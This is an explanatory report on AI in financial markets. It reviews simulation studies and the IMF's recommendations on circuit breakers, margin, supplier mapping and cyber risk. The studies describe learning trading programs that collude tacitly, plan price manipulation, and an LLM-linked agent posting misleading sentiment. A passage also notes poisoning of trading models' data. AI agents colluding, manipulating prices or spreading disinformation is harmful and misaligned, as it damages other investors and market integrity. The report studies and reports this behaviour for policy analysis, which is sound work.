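The programs arrived at this pattern through trial and error, without planning it. Early in training, aggressive trading appeared profitable because the rivals were acting at random. Once all the programs traded aggressively, it earned less, and their estimates of its profit fell. Occasional experiments then showed that trading less aggressively earned more after a moderate price move. When all the programs did this, the next price move was moderate too, so the pattern sustained itself. After a large move, aggressive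 trading was still the best choice, and this served as the punishment.

Random trading stops the trigger from working. If noise traders buy 1,000 shares in the example, the price reaches $107 even though nobody cheated. But in very noisy markets the programs still made more than competitive profits, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose noise traders buy 10,000 shares. Two speculators who bought 4,000 each pay $118 and lose $24,000 each, while two who bought 3,000 each lose only $12,000. After a large loss, a program lowers its estimate of what aggressive trading earns and seldom tries it again, so it doesn't learn that the loss was bad luck. The error from a lucky gain doesn't last as long, because the program repeats the trade and corrects its estimate.

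Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. It is the same "hot stove" effect that led Q-learners to leave sound funds in the ECB working paper's game. The shared mistake hurt the programs in that game, but it is profitable here because the programs all trade too cautiously at once.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls collusion through a price trigger "artificial intelligence" and collusion through over-pruning "artificial stupidity". Collusion appeared when noise was low or high, but not in between. Both kinds made markets less liquid and prices less informative. Both also grew stronger when there were fewer speculators, which is a reason to worry about market concentration even if no single firm dominates.

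### Is it really collusion, and would it last?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent. They concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the definition in an earlier study of pricing algorithms, because it comes from a learning bias.

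The choice of word matters in law, though it doesn't change the effect on other investors. Competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, and they would find neither here. Goldstein therefore thinks regulators may need a different approach to algorithms. But a ban seems hard to define, since a firm that trades cautiously because of a bad estimate looks much like one that is simply cautious.

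A more serious doubt is whether over-pruning would survive competition. In the table, a speculator who breaks ranks by trading more earns $20,000 instead of $18,000, which gives a firm with a better algorithm a reason to do so. Dou and colleagues wrote in their 2024 draft that this kind of collusion requires the programs to be "equally naive", but trading firms spend heavily to make theirs less naive than their rivals'. Collusion through the price trigger would withstand competition better, because whoever breaks ranks is punished.

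Over-pruning could last longer if a few suppliers dominate. In a 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues argued that collusion through over-pruning tends to arise when speculators build on the same underlying models and so share the same bias. They compared it to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. If they are right, a few dominant suppliers could weaken competition among their customers without the customers knowing.

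After studying collusion, the researchers examined manipulation in a follow-up that Goldstein describes. Its programs can plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. After good news, they push the price above the asset's value, attract traders who follow trends, and then sell. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, this happens when trend-following is strong. The result resembles the bubbles in Fan, Pelger and Yu, except that several programs create it together.

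### Simulations that point the other way

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) built a market in which AI market makers compete. Market makers earn the spread between the prices at which they buy and sell. The researchers found no evidence of collusion when two profit-seeking programs traded side by side. The average spread fell from 4.96 with the first program alone to 4.62 with both, and the two together earned less profit than the first had alone.

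This is weak evidence against collusion, however. A random process sets the market price in the simulation, so the programs can't influence it. Wang and colleagues name this as the likely reason for their result. The programs also see almost nothing of one another's behaviour, and the second trained against a rival with a fixed strategy, so they had little chance to learn to punish each other.

Another of their results looks less competitive. When the researchers paired two copies of the second program, the spread was 4.24, slightly wider than the 4.19 one copy charged alone. The copies quoted nearly identical prices and made a combined profit of 442, about the same as the 437 one copy made by itself. They hadn't learned to cooperate, but customers gained nothing from having a second supplier.

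Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested more advanced learning programs in a market calibrated to ten US stocks. The programs made prices more efficient and trading more liquid, but by less than fully rational traders would have. The shortfall grew with the number of AI traders, because each one's experiments moved prices and made it harder for the others to learn. As competition grew, the programs increased their positions too much, whereas those in Dou and colleagues' study traded too little.

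Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented collusion by hiding from the programs anything that depended on past trades. Their study therefore can't show that collusion is unlikely, but it suggests that having many AI traders can cause harm even without collusion. In Fan, Pelger and Yu's simulation, however, more traders improved prices.

### What simulations can and cannot establish

Dou and colleagues used a simulation to show that programs can earn cartel-like profits without communicating, and under which conditions they do. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real markets, and in their 2024 draft they called the study qualitative and a proof of concept.

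Goldstein defends the method by arguing that an algorithm, unlike a person, doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory or a real market. That is true of a Q-learning program, but a real market can still differ from the laboratory because real firms use different algorithms, replace those that lose money and face new competitors.

Results can also depend on small assumptions. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), the manipulation cycles depend on square-root price impact, which means that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a learning program also finds manipulative strategies in a simulated market, but the researchers stress that such strategies are hard to identify from real market data.

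There is no direct evidence of this kind of collusion because outsiders don't know which traders use which algorithms. Even the few Dutch firms that reported using reinforcement learning may not use it for trading. The possibility of collusion is a reason to collect data, but there is too little evidence to use it to explain today's prices.

### Manipulation, fraud and cyberattacks

People can also use AI to manipulate markets. The IMF team wrote of "well-documented instances" of AI-generated disinformation aimed at markets and referred readers to a box on manipulation and cyber risk, but the cases there don't quite match that description.

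The clearest case is from Hong Kong, where fraudsters reportedly used deepfake video and audio (AI-generated imitations of real people) to trick a finance worker into paying out $25 million in 2024. This was theft from a company, not an attempt to move a market. A 2023 ransomware attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China reportedly disrupted trading in US government bonds, but it had no known link to AI. In the third case, an online manipulation campaign reportedly targeted First Republic, a US bank, but it's unclear from the box whether AI was involved.

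The cases show how an attack could spread. Criminals could use a convincing fake to get into an important system, and a false story could set off a share sell-off or a bank run. The IMF team also reported that the financial sector's share of cyberattacks had more than doubled in a decade. Since 2017, one estimate of the most financial firms might lose in a year had risen from $300 million to $2.2 billion. These figures cover all kinds of cyberattacks, because no database of AI-assisted attacks existed.

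Trading algorithms could also spread disinformation. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a learning program that trades and controls an LLM, which posts to a social media feed that other traders read. A firm using such a system might spread misleading posts without anyone there having decided to.

The IMF team expected fraud, disinformation and deepfakes to become more sophisticated as AI advances. Attackers can also target AI systems, for example by corrupting the data behind a trading model, which could lead it to make bad trades. Some participants thought that corrupting data on a large scale could threaten the financial system.

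## What did the IMF ask supervisors to do, and what has been done?

Most financial rules apply regardless of the technology a firm uses. A fund is responsible for the orders its AI system places, whether it built the system or bought it. The IMF team thought existing rules addressed many of the risks, so most of its recommendations concern tools that regulators, exchanges and clearing houses already had.

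### Where regulators stood in 2024

IMF staff reviewed 26 financial authorities in 24 jurisdictions with large stock markets. Sixty-nine percent of the authorities had consulted firms about AI, and 65 percent had clarified how existing rules apply to it. Only 12 percent had issued principles, and one authority (4 percent) had taken enforcement action.

Governments had done more. Nearly all had acted on data protection and cybercrime, 79 percent had a national AI strategy, and 67 percent, or 16 of the 24 jurisdictions, had taken steps towards an AI law. The EU's AI Act probably accounts for most of those 16, since 11 of the 24 are in the European Economic Area.

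The lack of enforcement is hard to interpret. A regulator that fines a firm for a manipulative algorithm may not record the case as involving AI. It is also sensible for regulators to consult firms first when nobody knows how much AI the firms use.

Participants in the outreach agreed that supervisors should offer guidelines and best practices instead of strict rules, because the technology changes so quickly. They expected guidance on managing model risks, stress tests for extreme scenarios and clearer disclosure. Most also thought regulators should monitor markets and keep humans in charge of decisions. But many participants were banks, asset managers and exchanges that would have to obey any strict rules, and some others sold AI, so they would probably have preferred guidance whether or not it was the best policy. The academics also wanted "balanced" regulation, but that term is vague.

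In June 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission moved further away from new rules by withdrawing a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and investment advisers use predictive algorithms, including AI. The proposal concerned investor protection, so its withdrawal doesn't directly affect the IMF's recommendations on trading.

### Advice without deadlines

The IMF team set no thresholds or timetable. They suggested recalibrating circuit breakers without proposing a level, and they wanted nonbanks to disclose "AI-relevant information" without defining it. Some vagueness makes sense, since a limit that suits US shares could be wrong for a small bond market. But the vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether an authority has followed the advice.

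The IMF cannot give orders to national regulators, and neither can the Financial Stability Board (FSB) or IOSCO, the two international bodies that have done most of the later work. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and standard setters, but its decisions are not binding, according to its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). IOSCO is the securities regulators' organisation. Its main AI guidance, a "supervisory toolkit" from May 2026, is also non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The IMF's recommendations therefore change a market only if a national authority, an exchange or a clearing house acts on them.

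The IMF chapter did not prompt all the work that followed. It listed the FSB's November 2024 report on AI and financial stability as forthcoming, described IOSCO's project as already under way, and said IOSCO might issue guidance by early 2025. That March, IOSCO published *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a consultation report on uses and risks, and the toolkit followed 14 months later. At the time of the consultation report, some regulators were applying existing rules to AI while others were writing new ones, according to Finextra's *IOSCO publishes report on artificial intelligence in capital markets*.

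### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. The pause interrupts the selling spiral and gives buyers time to judge whether the news justifies the fall, and firms time to raise cash or switch off a faulty program.

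The IMF asked regulators and trading venues to decide whether AI-driven crashes call for new circuit breakers or changes to existing ones. They could change the size of the price move that triggers a halt, the period over which the exchange measures it, or the length of the halt. A tight limit stops trading even when prices are only adjusting to bad news, while a loose one lets a crash go further.

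The chapter also cautioned that badly designed circuit breakers can worsen volatility and interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with information. For example, if traders expect a halt once prices fall 7 percent, those who must sell that day may rush to sell at 6 percent and push the price to the limit. A learning program could start doing the same without anyone intending it. A halt in one market can also send sellers to another that is still open.

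The IMF also suggested testing algorithms in controlled environments to see how they behave in extreme conditions. This would catch a program that fails on its own. To catch a crash caused by several firms' programs reacting to one another, a regulator would have to run them in the same simulated market, which would be difficult because firms guard their trading code closely.

### Margin

The IMF team recommended that regulators, trading venues and clearing houses review both initial and variation margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. Traders post initial margin as a buffer when they open a position, and variation margin to cover losses as prices move. The team recommended the review because a rapid fall in prices can leave traders very little time to find the cash.

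In a hypothetical example of the danger, a fund holds $100 million of share-index futures. The clearing house requires initial margin of 5 percent, so the fund has posted $5 million, and it keeps another $3 million in cash. Prices then fall 4 percent in ten minutes.

1. The fund has lost $4 million and owes that amount in variation margin.
2. The clearing house's model responds to the higher volatility by raising initial margin to 8 percent. On futures now worth $96 million, that comes to $7.68 million, or $2.68 million more than the fund has posted.
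3. The fund owes $6.68 million in total and is $3.68 million short.
4. Every dollar of futures it sells frees 8 cents of margin, so it has to sell $46 million of them, nearly half its position, into a falling market.

If initial margin had stayed at 5 percent, the fund would have needed to sell only $16 million. Raising the margin protects the clearing house but adds to the selling, which is why regulators worry about "procyclical" margin models.

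One remedy is to require more margin in calm times. With a constant 8 percent margin, the fund's $5 million would have supported only $62.5 million of futures. The same fall would have cost $2.5 million, which the fund could have paid from its cash without selling anything. But traders can do less business on ordinary days when margins are higher, which may make markets less liquid.

Much of this agenda comes from a 2022 review by banking, payments and securities standard setters and has nothing to do with AI. The standard setters wanted traders to prepare better for large margin calls. They also called for a review of initial margin levels outside periods of stress and of the tools for making margin models less procyclical. Clearing houses may therefore change their margin models for reasons unrelated to AI.

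IOSCO's toolkit doesn't fill the gap on trading rules. Its detailed tools cover governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. These all concern how a single firm runs its AI, while circuit breakers and margin apply to the whole market. Exchanges and clearing houses can still adjust circuit breakers and margin without waiting for IOSCO.

### Markets without an exchange

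Most bonds trade over the counter, meaning that buyer and seller agree the deal directly and not on an exchange. Outsiders may learn little about the price, and there may be no central venue that can call a halt. The IMF team wanted regulators to be ready in case AI spreads in these markets, and offered a long list of measures:

- collecting and publishing more detailed data on transactions
- making firms allow for sudden losses of liquidity in their risk management
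- giving market makers better incentives to keep trading
- encouraging more trades to go through clearing houses, and requiring margin on derivatives that don't

In a crisis, central banks could also lend to the banks that make markets, or ease funding conditions for nonbank dealers. That could stop a panic, but dealers who count on a rescue have less reason to hold their own buffers.

These are general measures for fragile markets, and several already existed in 2024. International standards for margin on uncleared derivatives, for example, date from 2013. Linking the measures to AI is still mostly a precaution, because participants in the outreach expected AI to spread first in equities and derivatives.

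### Mapping what firms share

Supervisors can't tell whether firms share a weakness unless they know what the firms' AI depends on. The IMF team recommended asking financial institutions to regularly map the data, models and technology behind their AI systems. Suppose three funds each buy a research tool from a different vendor. Their maps might show that all three tools use the same language model, run on the same cloud service and read news from the same supplier. None of the funds could discover this alone, so a supervisor has to collect the maps and compare them.

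Existing rules made firms assess the combined effects of their models but did not require a joint assessment of the data behind them. If models are trained on the same data and it doesn't cover a full financial cycle, all of them may perform poorly in a downturn.

A year later, in October 2025, the FSB told the G20 that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks to the financial system, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB listed dependence on outside suppliers and market correlations among the hardest risks to monitor, because data are limited and firms' use of AI is not transparent. Supervisors would need to measure these correlations to detect the herding that worried the IMF's participants.

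The FSB (2025), in a press release on the same report, offered authorities direct and proxy indicators. For example, the number of firms that use a particular model would be a direct measure of adoption, and job advertisements would be a proxy. The FSB also included a case study of the AI supply chain, which examined how critical the main suppliers are, how concentrated the supply is and whether firms could switch suppliers. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, summed up the FSB's AI work in terms close to the IMF's, saying that adoption was growing but "not yet transformational", existing rules dealt with many vulnerabilities, and data gaps remained.

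IOSCO's toolkit gives supervisors more practical help. It suggests indicators of AI use, ways to gather them (including inspections, surveys and document requests), and sample questions for firms. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, advise firms to keep a central inventory of their AI, which would be a first step towards the IMF's map. The three lawyers expect the practices to influence supervisors even without legal force. The FSB planned to issue the final version later in 2026 for the G20, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*.

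Even a complete map of suppliers would miss some herding. The LLMs that Ross and colleagues tested would have looked diverse on such a map, but they made similar trading errors. To find such similarities, supervisors would also have to compare what the models do.

### Identifying large traders

The IMF wanted authorities to give each large trader a unique identifier, whether or not it is a bank, and to make it report its activities to its broker. A firm may send orders through five brokers, each of which sees only part of its trading. With a single identifier, a regulator can add up the orders and work out who was selling in a crash. IOSCO discussed the idea in 2011, and the United States adopted a large-trader rule that year.

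A trader's identity doesn't show how the firm decided to trade, so the IMF also wanted nonbanks to disclose information about their AI. Regulators would have to word the question carefully, because the Dutch regulator AFM found that the wording can change a firm's answer.

IOSCO's toolkit could help regulators ask better questions of the firms they already supervise, but it doesn't bring lightly regulated trading firms under closer supervision. The IMF also recommended that nonbanks hold more liquid assets and manage risk better, which would help in a crisis whatever its cause.

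More reporting is useful only if supervisors can process it. Some of the supervisors IMF staff consulted were already using AI to spot anomalies in large data sets. The chapter cites a Cambridge survey in which 79 percent of advanced economies had adopted supervisory technology in 2023, compared with 54 percent of emerging and developing ones. Both figures had risen by more than 20 percentage points in a year. A country counts as an adopter even if its tools are unrelated to trading.

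### Critical AI providers

A bank regulator may have no authority over the company that supplies a bank's AI. The IMF recommended a coordinated approach so that a provider serving many countries would not face a different definition of "critical" in each. It wanted the definition to include AI models in common use, and it wanted authorities to identify which computing providers each AI provider depends on.

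The EU has gone furthest towards overseeing technology providers directly. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate providers as critical and inspect them. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain's regime for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. It lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and gives financial regulators powers over the services they provide.

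Parliaments passed both laws before October 2024, so neither is a response to the IMF. The European list only partly meets the recommendation because it covers the large cloud companies, through which many firms rent AI models, but none of the 19 companies listed is primarily a developer of language models. If many funds depended on one developer's model through several clouds, supervisors could oversee every cloud company without overseeing the model.

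### Cyberattacks

The last group of recommendations concerns protocols for preventing, responding to and recovering from attacks. AI systems need the same protection as other software, plus protection against attackers who corrupt the data a model learns from, manipulate its output or extract its code. The IMF team therefore wanted security at every stage, from design or purchase to daily operation. A trading firm might, for example, check its data for tampering before each retraining and keep an older version of the model ready.

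Cybersecurity has become the most urgent part of the agenda. In April 2026, IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva warned that the global financial system was not ready for AI's cybersecurity threats, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* described how extreme losses from an attack could strain funding, raise doubts about firms' solvency and disrupt wider markets. Shared software, cloud services and payment networks help the damage spread.

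IOSCO reacted in the same month by announcing, when it released the toolkit, that it was examining how its AI work should reflect faster attacks and the need for more continuous checks, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit had taken two years to produce, which is slow compared with the pace of the threat.

### How the IMF's emphasis moved

By October 2026 the IMF was more worried about investment in AI than about the use of AI in trading. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a summary of that month's stability report, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) named three growing risks: an AI-driven market correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. The report's two analytical chapters covered hedge funds and tokenization (recording assets as digital tokens), according to the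 IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026) page.

A correction could begin if AI companies' profits or investment disappoint. The IMF was especially concerned about circular deals, in which a company invests in an AI firm that promises to buy its products. If the AI firm gets into trouble, the investor loses both the value of its stake and the sales it expected. IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. These involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

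Borrowing could make a fall in AI shares worse. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the largest data centre operators now issue 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. Hedge funds' gross equity positions and margin loans together equal about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP. A fall could therefore set off the same forced selling that the 2024 team feared, even if people made every trading decision.

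In its April 2026 stability report, the IMF considered a slowdown in AI investment caused by a prolonged conflict and judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". Six months later, however, it counted an AI correction among its three main risks.

In more than 70 percent of reported cyberattacks in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw that the provider had had little or no time to fix, more than double the share in 2021. Vamvakidis and Wu expected advanced AI to speed up both attack and defence.

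The policy advice changed accordingly. Vamvakidis and Wu called for limits on borrowing in AI, private credit and other nonbank sectors, partly through capital requirements and caps on banks' exposure to them. They also wanted financial institutions to report cyber incidents better and test their resilience. They repeated the 2024 call for oversight of critical suppliers.
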